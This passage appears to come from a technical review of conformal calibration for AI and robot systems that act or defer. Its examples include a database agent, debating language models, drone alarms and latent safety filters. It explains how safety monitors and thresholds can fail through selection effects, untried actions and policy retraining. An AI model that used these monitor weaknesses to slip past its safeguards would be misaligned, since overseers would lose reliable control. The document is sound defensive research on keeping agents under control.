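LUCCa's regions depend on the robot's position, so the method needs new calibration data for every map. A car would have to drive down an icy road before LUCCa could locate the ice. Its successor, OCULAR, uses a view of the ground ahead instead of the robot's position (Marques and Berenson, *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, 2026).

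Each pixel in the robot's camera image has a label, such as a type of surface. OCULAR projects the labelled image onto a flat map of the area in front of the robot and uses a neural network to compress the result to six numbers. The decision tree then divides the space of velocities, actions and compressed images. The rest of the method is the same as in LUCCa.

In the main coverage test, OCULAR calibrated on three maps and predicted movement on a fourth. The table gives the range over four such tests with a 90% coverage target. Region size is the median volume relative to the smallest suitably shaped region that would reach 90% coverage.

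| Method | Data from the tested map | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Region size, normal ground | Region size, slippery ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | no | 90% | 6% | 0.99–1.00 | 0.02 |
| Single threshold | yes | 100% | 62–72% | 40–53 | 0.67–0.89 |
| LUCCa | yes | 91% | 93–94% | 1.06–1.11 | 1.11–1.14 |
| OCULAR | no | 91% | 91–94% | 1.00–1.05 | 1.11–1.15 |

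The single threshold produced regions that were far too large on normal ground and too small on slippery ground. Both local methods met the target on each surface with regions close to the smallest possible size, and OCULAR did so without any data from the tested map.

The test favoured the local methods in some respects. The simulation had only two kinds of ground, which behaved identically on every map, and OCULAR had between 176,000 and 242,000 calibration transitions. The figures for each surface average over many states and actions, so they don't show coverage for any single state-action pair. The guarantee assumes that transitions on the new map are exchangeable with the calibration data. As Marques and Berenson point out, the robot must have driven over some ice before the method can detect that ice makes the robot's movement less predictable.

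### Picking the safest-looking candidate

In the X-ray example, choosing between actions did not weaken the certificate. The diagnosis is the same whatever the doctor does, so one prediction set works for all four actions. If the set contains the true diagnosis, the worst-case utilities are valid for every action at once.

An agent that proposes ten commands has to judge the harm from each one separately. Suppose all ten are harmful and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the safety check. If the agent runs the safest-looking command whenever at least one passes, it will cause harm in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of such cases, although the check misses only 5% of harmful commands.

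One remedy is to check each candidate at the stricter error level α/10. The chance of any wrong approval is then at most α, even if the errors are dependent. At α = 5%, each check uses an error level of 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration cases and blocks many safe commands.

A more efficient remedy is to calibrate on the selected action. For each calibration case, the operator runs the whole procedure, generating ten candidates and selecting one, then records the selected action's risk score and whether it caused harm. Each case is then a complete decision, and its score already includes the effect of selection. If past and future decisions are exchangeable, conformal risk control applies without a correction for the number of candidates.

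*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robot arms. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposes one action, and adding random noise to it produces several candidates, eight in the main setting. A scoring function selects one candidate. A separate model then scores the risk that this candidate will violate a safety limit, mainly on contact force, and the robot abstains if the score is above the threshold.

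With BOKBO at a 5% target, the robot carried out 80% of the selected actions, and 3.1% of these were violations, compared with 8.6% when it never abstained. A threshold tuned on held-out data, without any guarantee, did nearly as well on average, with 3.4% violations and 79% of actions carried out. But its violation rate varied more, with the middle 90% of values ranging from 2.0% to 14.3%, compared with 1.8% to 6.1% for BOKBO.

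Singh and colleagues state that their rule limits P(harmful given acted) to 5%, but, like CORA's rule, it bounds P(acted and harmful). When 80% of the selected actions are carried out, up to 6.25% of those carried out can be harmful. In tests, the share of harmful actions stayed within 5% on 86% of random splits, and on 94% with a larger dataset.

The guarantee is an average, and the errors fell mainly on a few tasks. With a single threshold for all ten tasks, the limit held on only 71% of splits for picking up ketchup. Calibrating each task separately raised the lowest figure for any task to 93%, and the robot then carried out 74% of the selected actions.

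Calibration on selected actions is valid only for the selection procedure that produced them. During calibration, the noise that generated the candidates had a standard deviation of at most 0.20. When Singh and colleagues raised it to 0.25, 8.7% of executed actions were violations, and the limit held on only 34% of splits. Adding candidates or changing the function that selects among them would also require new calibration data.

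The experiment also showed that disagreement between candidates can be a poor risk score. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the amount of added noise and almost none with violations. When the candidates came from the model's own random choices instead, disagreement carried some information about safety, though less than the trained predictor did.

### Actions that nobody tried

The X-ray and film datasets are also convenient because one diagnosis or rating gives the utility of every action, including those not taken. An agent's log doesn't show what would have happened under other actions. If an engineer archived a table, for example, nobody knows whether deleting it would have caused harm.

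Some state-action pairs therefore have no informative neighbours. Suppose a log contains 10,000 decisions, only ten of which deleted an entire database. At α = 5%, a rule that uses only neighbours with the same action needs 19 of them, so it always defers on such a deletion. A rule whose distance gives the action little weight will instead find 19 cases in which someone archived a similar database. Its threshold will be finite but based on the risk of archiving.

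Having enough neighbours with the right action may not be sufficient, because people choose actions for reasons that the log doesn't record. In the earlier case, half the tables have a backup, but the log doesn't mention backups. If engineers delete a table only after checking that it has a backup, every logged deletion is harmless. An agent that deletes similar tables without checking will still cause harm half the time. The calibration cases and the agent's deletions are therefore not exchangeable, even though they look identical in the log.

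If engineers chose only on the basis of recorded information, logged deletions in a given state reflect the risk of deleting there. A local threshold then needs only enough nearby deletions, but a threshold for a wider region also has to correct for the mix of states. Suppose engineers deleted old logs in 50% of cases and billing tables in 1%. Old logs would then be heavily overrepresented among the deletions. The operator can restore the original mix with weighted conformal prediction, which weights each case by one divided by the probability of the action in that state. Old logs get a weight of 2 and billing tables a weight of 100. If nobody ever deletes billing tables, no weight can correct for their absence. Zhu and colleagues point to work by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès (2021) on conformal prediction for treatments that patients did not receive.

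The direct solution is to collect the missing outcomes. Marques and Berenson could simulate every combination of position, velocity and acceleration on a grid. The operator of a database agent can run commands on a copy, or choose at random between deleting and archiving in a small share of cases where a mistake would be easy to undo. Random choice keeps the engineers' hidden reasons from influencing which action is taken, and makes the probability of each action known. Where a mistake would be irreversible, random choice is unacceptable, and if a copy can't reproduce the consequences, the agent has to defer.

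## What have nearest-neighbour methods achieved in systems that act or defer?

Question-answering benchmarks avoid the problem of untried actions because they record the correct answer whether or not the system acts. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a nearest-neighbour rule for this setting in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*. Three language models answer a multiple-choice question, read each other's responses and answer again, for up to four rounds. After each round, the system either acts by giving the group's leading answer or lets the debate continue. If it hasn't acted after the fourth round, it defers to a person. A wrong answer counts as harm.

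### A lower bound on correctness

The system reduces each round to a state u made of two numbers: the average probability that the models give to their favourite answer, and its lead over the runner-up. (An appendix defines the first number as a share of votes. With three voters, a rule that requires unanimity and a rule that requires a share of 90% would then be the same rule. They acted on 94% and 33% of the questions in one benchmark, so the experiments must have used graded probabilities.)

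Let q(u) be the probability that the current answer is correct at state u. The system finds the k calibration debates whose states at the same round are nearest to u, and computes

lower bound = (share of the k neighbours with a correct answer) − b − √(ln(12/δ) / 2k).

It does this for k = 128, 256 and 512, and acts if the largest of the three values is at least 1 − α. The 12 is the three neighbourhood sizes multiplied by the four rounds.

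The term b is a *bias correction* for the difference between the neighbours' states and the new one. The bounds on coverage at a single state assumed a limit on how fast risk changes with the state. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the correction from data. They set aside a fifth of the calibration data and fit a smooth curve that predicts correctness from the state. They then set b to the largest difference in predicted correctness between any two of these cases that are no farther apart than u and its k-th neighbour.

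The last term allows for chance variation in the neighbours' outcomes. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of k independent outcomes is likely to be from its expected value. With δ = 0.03 and k = 512, the term is √(ln 400 / 1024), or 0.0765. If 507 of the 512 neighbours were correct and b is 0.01, the lower bound is just over 0.90, so the system acts at α = 0.10. If only 500 were correct, the bound is 0.89 and the debate continues.

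The proof runs as follows.

1. Fix all the states. This also fixes the neighbours, and their outcomes are independent. For one round and one k, the share of correct neighbours exceeds its expected value by more than the sampling term with probability at most δ/12.
2. That expected value is at most b above q(u).
3. Over all 12 combinations, the chance that any lower bound lies above the true q(u) is at most δ.
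4. If none does, the system acts only where q(u) is at least 1 − α.

Wang and colleagues add a third allowance, ε, for information that the two numbers leave out, and arrive at

P(the system acts and is wrong) ≤ δ + α + ε = β.

The operator chooses the total budget β. The researchers fixed δ at 0.03 and ε at 0.02, so α = β − 0.05. The error rate among the answers given is at most α + ε + δ/p, where p is the share of questions on which the system acts.

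The first three steps hold at every state, which is a stronger result than the final inequality. At any given state, at most a fraction δ of calibration sets produce a bound that is too high.

### Four assumptions

No useful method can promise this for every distribution, and Wang and colleagues call their guarantee "conditional, not distribution-free". It rests on four assumptions:

- The calibration debates and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. (The paper also allows exchangeable cases, but Hoeffding's inequality needs independence.)
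- The state and the answer depend only on the debate so far.
- The correction b is at least as large as the true bias.
- The *representation gap*, explained below, is at most ε.

If the third or fourth assumption fails with some probability, that probability adds to the bound.

Wang and colleagues concede that no finite sample guarantees a large enough bias correction b, because a smooth curve can miss an abrupt drop in correctness. When they doubled b at β = 0.15, the share of questions answered fell by only two or three percentage points, and they conclude that the original correction was already conservative. A simpler explanation is that b was almost zero for most of the answered questions. At β = 0.15 the bound has to reach 0.90, and with 512 neighbours it can't exceed 1 − 0.0765 = 0.9235. The system therefore acts only where b is below 0.024, and after doubling only where the original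 b was below 0.012. The test doesn't show that the true bias was also close to zero for those questions.

Wang and colleagues' fourth assumption is that the representation gap is at most ε wherever q(u) is at least 1 − α. This gap is how far the probability of a correct answer, given the full debate transcript, lies below q(u). It can arise because q(u) averages over debates that end with identical probabilities, even if the models reached the answer independently in one debate and a confident model persuaded the others in another.

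This can't hold on a benchmark as written, because a full transcript practically identifies the question, and each question has one correct answer. The probability that an answer is correct, given the transcript, is therefore close to 0 or 1. For a wrong answer at a state with q(u) = 95%, the gap is about 95 percentage points instead of two.

The bound on wrong actions needs much less. If the system decided only once, after the last round, its decision would depend on the state alone. The bound would then hold without ε, because q(u) is already the right average over all transcripts with that state. With several rounds, ε has to cover a selection effect, because the questions still open in round three are those on which the system hasn't acted, and they may be harder than other questions with the same state. But under this weaker reading, the guarantee concerns risk conditional on only two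 numbers, which is r(x, a) for a very sparse record, like the database log that doesn't mention backups.

The researchers looked for a gap by comparing a predictor based on the favourite's probability and its lead over the runner-up with one that used two more numbers. One of these, the runner-up's probability, can be calculated from the first two, so the second predictor had only one new feature. Among answered questions, the two predictions differed by at most 0.021. This comparison can't detect a gap that comes from the subject of the question or the quality of the arguments.

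### Results on six benchmarks

Wang and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, calibrated on one half and tested on the other, and averaged over ten splits. The table gives the main results.

| Benchmark | Questions | Errors if the system always answers after round 4 | Budget β | Share answered | Correct among answered | Share answered without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 8,678 | 24% | 31% | 28% | 89% | 62% |
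| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 8,312 | 16% | 38% | 71% | 94% | 84% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 2,590 | 5% | 22% | 76% | 97% | 100% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 2,395 | 8% | 33% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 756 | 34% | 76% | 9% | 70% | 100% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 546 | 28% | 77% | 53% | 83% | 100% |

On the four larger benchmarks, the system answered between 2.3% and 4.4% of all questions incorrectly. On BIG-Bench Hard, it stopped after 1.8 debate rounds on average and answered the same share of questions, with the same accuracy, as a version that decided only after round four.

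Without the bias correction, the system gave about two to three times as many wrong answers on the larger benchmarks. On MuSR and GPQA, it answered every question and got 36% and 40% wrong. The correction mattered less at a strict budget. At β = 0.15 on MMLU-Pro, leaving it out raised the share of all questions answered from 30% to 38% and the share answered wrongly from 0.6% to 0.9%.

Wang and colleagues describe the low activity on the two small benchmarks as intended, because the system is meant to defer when it has little calibration data. On MuSR it deferred on every question in eight of the ten splits because the procedure that sets the budget found no acceptable value. The local bound can't have caused this, since at β = 0.76, α is 0.71 and the bound has to reach only 0.29. In the other two MuSR splits, the system must have answered about 45% of the questions, about 30% of them wrongly.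 On GPQA it deferred on every question in only two splits.

### What does meeting the budget show?

In every row of the table, the budget is larger than the error rate of a system that always answers after the last round, so such a system would meet all six budgets without calibration. All nine alternative methods that Wang and colleagues tested also met them.

The budgets are large because the researchers chose them so that wrong answers would use at most 10% of the budget on held-out training data. They multiplied the final-round error rate by a factor, picking the factor that gave the most answers within that limit. The paper's headline result is that the system used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the four larger benchmarks. This is close to the 10% limit used to choose the budgets, so it is weak evidence about the bound.

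Tying the budget to the error rate also allows more errors where the models are worse. When Wang and colleagues set a separate budget for each subject in MMLU-Pro, the budget for law was 80%, and 27% of the answers the system gave were wrong. The budget for mathematics was 14%, and the system answered none of the questions. In BIG-Bench Hard, one subtask had a budget of 119%. Six others, on which the models made almost no mistakes, had budgets of 2% or less, so the system deferred on every question in them.

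A second experiment was a fairer test because it applied the same budget to every benchmark. Each cell shows the share of questions answered and, in brackets, the share of all questions that were answered wrongly.

| Budget β | LogiQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge | BIG-Bench Hard | MuSR and GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 0% | 30% (0.6%) | 0% | 75% (1.1%) | 0% |
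| 20% | 0% | 49% (1.6%) | 74% (2.3%) | 80% (2.0%) | 0% |
| 30% | 22% (2.4%) | 64% (3.1%) | 97% (3.9%) | 84% (2.8%) | 0% |

The rate of wrong answers stayed far below the budget in every cell. But MMLU-Pro at a 15% budget is the only cell where the system answered some questions and answering all of them would have exceeded the budget, since the final-round error rate is 15.7%. The system answered 30% of the questions there, and 98% of those answers were right.

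Conformal risk control with a single threshold answered 98% of the same questions and gave wrong answers to 14.8% of all questions. It bounds the same quantity, P(acted and wrong), without a bias correction or a representation gap. An operator who cares only about that average, not where the errors fall, has little reason to prefer the local rule.

### Tuned thresholds do equally well

A rule that answers fewer questions will usually be more accurate, so Wang and colleagues also tuned a single threshold on the favourite answer's probability until it answered about as many questions as the local rule. The single threshold's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the local rule's on all four larger benchmarks. A trained classifier with a tuned threshold was 1.6 points more accurate than the local rule on LogiQA and within 0.3 points of it on the others. On ARC-Challenge, the classifier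 answered 85% of the questions, compared with 76% for the local rule.

The tie probably arises because both numbers in a debate's state measure how strongly the models favour one answer. The nearest neighbours are therefore debates with similar confidence. If correctness rises with confidence, requiring a high share of correct neighbours amounts to a cut-off on confidence. Dropping the second number made almost no difference. At β = 0.15, the system answered 31% of MMLU-Pro instead of 30%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether neighbours could help detect a danger that the confidence score misses, such as the billing tables in the database example. Testing that would require a state with information that the score lacks.

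Wang and colleagues present their contribution as a way to turn a declared budget into a rule before deployment, without a search for each task. They state that they do not aim to beat tuned thresholds. Their description of the contribution fits the fixed-budget experiment well but the main experiment less well, because choosing the budget factor on training data is also a search for each task.

Average results can hide how often a tuned threshold exceeds its error limit. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tuned thresholds on 200 simulated calibration cases so that the observed error rate among accepted cases was at most 5%. On new data, the error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Thresholds set with a high-probability bound never exceeded the limit in these trials. Such a bound also works for a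 single global threshold, so this result doesn't specifically favour nearest-neighbour methods.

Zhou and Wang broke exchangeability by calibrating on three simulated groups and testing on three others. The thresholds with a high-probability bound then exceeded their limits in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with a permitted rate of 10%.

### How many neighbours does a small risk require?

The sampling term alone explains why the first row of the fixed-budget table is empty. At β = 0.10 the bound must reach 0.95, but even if every neighbour is correct and b is zero, it can reach only 0.847 with 128 neighbours, 0.892 with 256 and 0.924 with 512. At β = 0.15 only the largest neighbourhood can reach the required 0.90, so choosing among three sizes gained nothing. A version fixed at 512 neighbours answered slightly more questions, 33% instead of 30%. The results also depend heavily on δ and ε.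 At β = 0.15, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.05 raises the required bound to 0.93, and the system stops answering.

To certify smaller risks, the operator needs more neighbours or a better inequality. Suppose none of the k neighbours had a bad outcome and b is zero. The sampling term then has to be at most α, which gives

k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / (2α²),

where δ′ is the failure probability for one combination of round and neighbourhood size. In the system above it is 0.03/12 = 0.0025.

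Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful here because it covers averages of any size, including those near one half, where luck plays a much larger role. For yes-or-no outcomes there is an exact calculation. If the neighbours' average risk were above α, the chance of seeing no bad outcome would be below (1 − α)ᵏ. (This holds even if the neighbours' risks differ, since equal risks make a clean record most likely.) Setting this to at most δ′ gives

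k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

Zhou and Wang derive both formulas. The table applies them with δ′ = 0.0025.

| Risk to certify | Neighbours needed, Hoeffding | Neighbours needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 57 |
| 5% | 1,199 | 117 |
| 1% | 29,958 | 597 |
| 0.1% | about 3 million | 5,989 |

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the exact bound as roughly twice as tight as Hoeffding's at small risks. The advantage is much larger when no errors have been observed, and it grows as the risk shrinks. In simulations with 200 calibration cases, Zhou and Wang found that the system could not act under Hoeffding's inequality in eight of nine settings. In one of those eight, it could act on 55% of cases under the exact bound.

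The exact bound would have let the system act at β = 0.10 for the debating models, because with 512 correct neighbours it gives a lower bound of 0.988 before the bias correction. Wang and colleagues mention a different refinement that accounts for the variance of the outcomes, but they expect only a modest gain from it.

On MMLU-Pro the system searched about 3,300 calibration debates, so even 597 neighbours would be 18% of them, which is hardly local. The system also has to defer if any of the 597 had a bad outcome. If the true risk is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, that will happen in 45% of calibration sets. Bias increases the number of neighbours needed. If b is 0.5%, an operator who wants to certify a 1% risk has to show that the neighbours' average risk is at most 0.5%, which takes 1,196 neighbours with no bad outcomes.

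### Distance to known dangers as a score

Robot researchers have used nearest neighbours with far less data, for a different kind of guarantee. Feldman and colleagues' drone alarm misses at most a chosen share of unsafe flights. It stores the states at which a person stopped earlier flights as unsafe, and scores a new state by its distance to the nearest of them. The alarm sounds if this distance is at most r. This threshold is the same for every state, so only the score depends on the new state's neighbours.

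To set r from N stored unsafe states:

1. For each stored state, compute the distance to the nearest *other* stored state.
2. Sort these N distances.
3. Let r be the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest.

With 25 unsafe states and α = 0.2, r is the 21st smallest distance. The smallest possible α is 1/26, or 3.8%.

This procedure uses the same states to define the score and to calibrate it, which split conformal prediction doesn't allow. It is still valid, because the exact method would add the new unsafe state to the pool before computing every state's distance to its nearest neighbour. That treats all N + 1 states alike, so the rank argument applies to their distances. Leaving the new state out can only lengthen the other states' distances, which can only make r larger and the alarm more sensitive. The operator can therefore compute r once, in advance. If ties between different pairs of states are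 impossible, the chance of catching an unsafe state exceeds 1 − α by at most 2/(N + 1).

The guarantee extends from single states to whole flights. A flight counts as unsafe from its first unsafe state, and an earlier alarm can only help, so

P(no alarm | the flight becomes unsafe) ≤ α.

This bounds the miss rate, P(acted given harmful), by α. If 52% of flights would crash and α is 0.1, at most 5.2% of all flights crash without a warning.

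The method works with 25 cases because its guarantee is much weaker than the bound for the debating models. It does not require smoothness, but its miss rate is an average and does not bound the risk at the drone's current state.

In unfamiliar states, the debate system does not act, because it requires evidence of success nearby, whereas the drone's alarm stays silent unless a known danger is nearby. In one test, Feldman and colleagues collected failures only from flights that started in one half of a room. The miss rate rose well above its 5% limit as more test flights started in the other half, where the obstacles were different. They also tried sounding the alarm when a state was far from every recorded safe state, but this gave many false alarms because new flights often start far from recorded ones.

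### Results for quadcopters and simulated flight tests

Feldman and colleagues get fewer false alarms by subtracting the squared distance to the nearest safe state from the squared distance to the nearest unsafe one. The threshold rule still works for this score. In simulations, a quadcopter flew among obstacles that its controller didn't know about, and 52% of flights collided. With 25 unsafe flights as data and α = 0.2, none of 50 test flights collided without an alarm. Over 20 repetitions with 500 test flights each, missed failures stayed within the limit at every level of α.

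Among standard classifiers calibrated on the same data, only a random forest that gave safe and unsafe flights equal weight raised as few false alarms as the nearest-neighbour method. Calibrating the forest required setting aside ten of the 25 unsafe flights, so it could not guarantee a miss rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

In a second test, the drone used a camera to steer through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 of them. The method compressed each image to 400 numbers before measuring distances, and the average miss rate again stayed within the limit. Linear compression led to fewer false alarms than a large pretrained image model.

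An alarm is more useful if the drone can respond to it. When the planned path entered the suspect region, a backup controller steered the drone towards a recorded safe flight. This cut collisions from 52% to 14% in 50 simulated flights. Simply forbidding the region reduced collisions only to 32%, because the drone took new paths and hit the corners of obstacles, where nobody had recorded a failure.

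The researchers then flew a real drone 30 times, on six routes, with a controller modified in the same way. The drone kept higher above a table and did not fly through a ladder that the original controller flew through in simulation. The danger score occasionally crossed its threshold. The researchers did not fly the real drone with the original controller, so these flights show that the method runs on hardware but don't measure how much safer it is.

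Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, adapted the alarm for test pilots, who need a warning before the aircraft becomes unsafe. They tested it only in simulation, on an aircraft with uncertain handling. The simulated pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way, and the flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity. The alarm has to sound at least a quarter of a second before the flight becomes unsafe, so a linear model predicts the aircraft's state that far ahead from its last three readings. The nearest-neighbour score is applied to that prediction.

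Across ten datasets with 50 unsafe flights each, and 500 test flights, the miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. Applying the same score directly to the recent readings, without the prediction step, led to more false alarms. A score based on the predicted sideways acceleration, the quantity that defines safety in this experiment, did better than the nearest-neighbour score. Feldman and colleagues recommend the nearest-neighbour score when such a quantity can't be specified or takes too long to compute in flight, but they have not yet tested it in such a case.

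## What happens to the guarantee when actions change the states that follow?

The actions of a drone or a database agent partly determine the situations it meets next, whereas a benchmark question stays the same whatever the system answered before it. For example, if a database agent renames a table, every later command in that session runs on the changed database.

An *episode* is one run of the agent, from request to finish. Its steps share a request, a history and often a mistake. An operator who records 50 episodes of 100 steps each has 5,000 steps, but if one misread request can spoil a whole episode, they may amount to only about 50 independent pieces of evidence. The pooled steps therefore need not be exchangeable, even when the episodes are. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) makes this point for robots that follow spoken-style directions through a building.

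The threshold also affects which states the agent reaches. Suppose the operator calibrates in a sandbox where the agent runs every command. In deployment the agent defers some commands, people handle them differently, and the agent continues from states that never occurred in the sandbox. Recalibrating on the new data changes the threshold, which changes the states again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a circular dependence. Predictions can also change outcomes. A lender who charges more to people with a high predicted risk of default may cause some of the defaults. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) handles this feedback by recalibrating in rounds.

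Retraining the agent affects the guarantee most, because a new policy (its rule for choosing actions) may lead it to states it never reached under the old one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that exchangeability fails at every policy update.

### Why similar past cases are not enough

A local threshold can still work after some changes in the mix of states. If billing tables become more common, the neighbours of a billing proposal are still billing proposals. But the threshold works only if such neighbours exist and the outcomes near them have not changed.

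A retrained agent can fail the first condition by trying commands on tables that its predecessor left alone. The second condition can fail even when there are many neighbours. Suppose the old agent ended each session by looking for broken reports and restoring any table they needed, and the retrained agent skips this check. Deleting a table is now riskier, even with the same state and command, because the harm depends on what the agent does later. All the neighbours come from sessions that included the check. Weighted conformal prediction doesn't fix this, because it corrects only for a new mix of states.

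Dependence within episodes also causes a particular problem for nearest neighbours, because the states most similar to a given state are often the steps just before and after it in the same episode. Nineteen harmless neighbours from one episode may provide little more evidence than one. Taking at most one neighbour from each episode reduces the problem but widens the neighbourhood.

### How small risks add up

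If every step carries a 1% risk of harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harm in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

To keep this chance at 5%, the operator would have to hold the risk per step to about 0.05%.

The 63% is also an upper limit for dependent steps, provided the risk at each step is at most 1% *whatever happened earlier in the episode*. An average risk of 1% per step is a much weaker condition. One agent could do all its harm in one episode out of 100, while another takes exactly one harmful step in every episode. A marginal guarantee for steps can be valid for both agents, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

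### Calibrating on whole episodes

The usual repair is to treat the episode as the case. The operator gives each calibration episode a single score, the worst score of any of its steps, and computes the usual conformal threshold from these scores. If the new episode's worst score is below the threshold, so are all its other scores. When the episodes are exchangeable, the rank argument gives

P(the prediction sets contain the true outcome at every step) ≥ 1 − α.

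Steps within an episode may depend on each other in any way, and episodes may differ in length.

Conformal risk control works in the same way for the database agent. The operator runs past requests in a sandbox, lets the agent execute every command, and records each command's risk score and whether it caused harm. In deployment, the agent ends the episode at the first command that scores τ or more. A calibration episode has loss 1 if a harmful command comes before that point. Raising τ only lets episodes run longer, so the loss never falls, and the usual rule limits the share of episodes with any harm to α. Ending the episode matters here. If a person took over one command and the agent then carried on, it would enter states that no recording contains. (The calculation also assumes that stopping halfway does no harm of its own.)

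Feliren and colleagues tested whole-episode calibration on navigation policies that choose the next viewpoint in a building. When they pooled steps and set α to 30%, the prediction sets for two of the policies contained only the top-ranked action under two of the three scores. This happened because those scores are zero for the top-ranked action, so the threshold is also zero when that action is correct in at least 70% of calibration steps. When they instead calibrated on the worst score from each episode, coverage of whole routes, averaged over 300 random splits, was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. It fell below the target when the test buildings differed from the calibration buildings. Coverage averaged over steps still met its target, but that is a weaker requirement, which a threshold set for whole routes easily meets.

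### Two latent safety filters

A *latent safety filter* uses a world model to protect a robot. The world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after an action. If it predicts a failure, the filter overrides the robot's controller.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrated such a safeguard for a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle. The bottle may be empty or full of rice, and the camera can't show which until rice spills. They recorded 50 spills and, for each one, took the highest spill probability the model predicted during the movement that caused it. With α = 12%, the threshold could miss at most five of the 50. The threshold was a predicted probability of 0.02 for a model with only a camera and 0.24 for a model that also had a touch sensor.

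In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the arm spilled rice 14% of the time with either model, which is close to the 12% limit. In 50 trials with an empty bottle, the arm completed the movement 60% of the time with the touch sensor, compared with 18% with the camera alone. Calibration thus made the weaker model about as safe as the better one, but the weaker model caused many needless interventions.

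Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, addressed a different weakness, which is that a world model can predict a safe outcome for an unsafe action when it is outside its training data. They trained several predictors and treated strong disagreement between them as a sign that the situation was unfamiliar. To set the disagreement threshold, they scored each trajectory by the 95th percentile of its disagreement values in simulation and the 90th on a real robot playing Jenga. Using the maximum would have been stricter, but noisy spikes pushed the threshold so high that the filter missed unfamiliar states.

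For the simulated tasks, the guarantee is that at least 95% of steps stay below the threshold in at least 95% of familiar trajectories. This limits false alarms but does not bound the rate of missed dangers. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack, failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement and 20% with the full method. The full method overrode the controller 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the simpler filter.

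### What whole-episode calibration costs

At α = 5% the operator needs at least 19 episodes to get a finite threshold, however many steps the episodes contain. Calibrating each of 100 step positions separately and dividing α among them would take at least 1,999. Seo and colleagues used more than the minimum of 19, calibrating on 500, 100 and 30 trajectories in their three tasks. Even with 30 trajectories and a 90% target, true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

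A longer episode has more chances to produce an extreme score, so the threshold has to allow for rarer events, which makes the prediction sets larger and more cautious at every step. Local calibration also becomes harder, because the operator needs at least 19 similar *episodes* and must judge how similar they are to the new one before it has unfolded.

Scoring whole episodes does not by itself preserve the guarantee when the policy changes. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) scores each simulated run of a power-grid controller by its largest error, and explicitly assumes that calibration runs and new runs use the same controller. If the operator knows that an update changes no episode's score by more than ρ, adding ρ to the threshold keeps the guarantee. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*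 uses such an allowance to carry a safety certificate from one policy to the next. Finding a ρ that is both correct and small is difficult.

### How far may a new policy depart from a safe one?

An agent knows one thing about its own retraining exactly: how likely the old and the new policy are to choose each action. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how much of a new policy to allow. They start from a safe policy π₀, whose average harm is known to be at most α, and a log of its actions and their outcomes. The new policy π₁ may be the product of any training method. The deployed policy chooses action a in state x with a probability proportional to

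min(π₁(a | x), β × π₀(a | x)).

A small β gives back the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy.

Suppose, in every state, the safe policy deletes a table with probability 2% and archives it otherwise, while the new policy deletes with probability 40%. The log holds 1,000 decisions by the safe policy. Twenty were deletions, and four of those caused harm. Archiving never caused harm. To estimate the harm under a candidate policy, the operator reweights the log. If the candidate deletes seven times as often as the safe policy, each logged deletion counts seven times. The rule also adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, as in ordinary conformal risk control, and gives it the largest weight any case could have.

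| β | Deletions under the deployed policy | Estimated harm | Estimate including the imaginary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 14% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 7.6 | 20% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 25% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 40% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

The search starts from the safe end and stops just before the value in the last column exceeds α. At α = 5%, this gives β = 7.6. To follow the policy with this β, the agent draws an action from the new policy, keeps a deletion with probability 7.6 × 0.02 / 0.40 = 38%, and draws again if it rejects the deletion.

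Stopping at the first violation matters because estimated harm may not rise steadily with β. Searching instead for the largest β that looks acceptable would favour values whose harm is, by chance, underestimated from the log.

With losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the deployed policy is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. The bound can be loose. In the example, one more harmful deletion in the log would lower β from 7.6 to 6.1, a relative change of about 25%. With ε = 0.25 the bound is 29%, although a rough calculation puts the true average harm at about 4.6%. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too costly to compute after several rounds of retraining, so the experiments use approximations.

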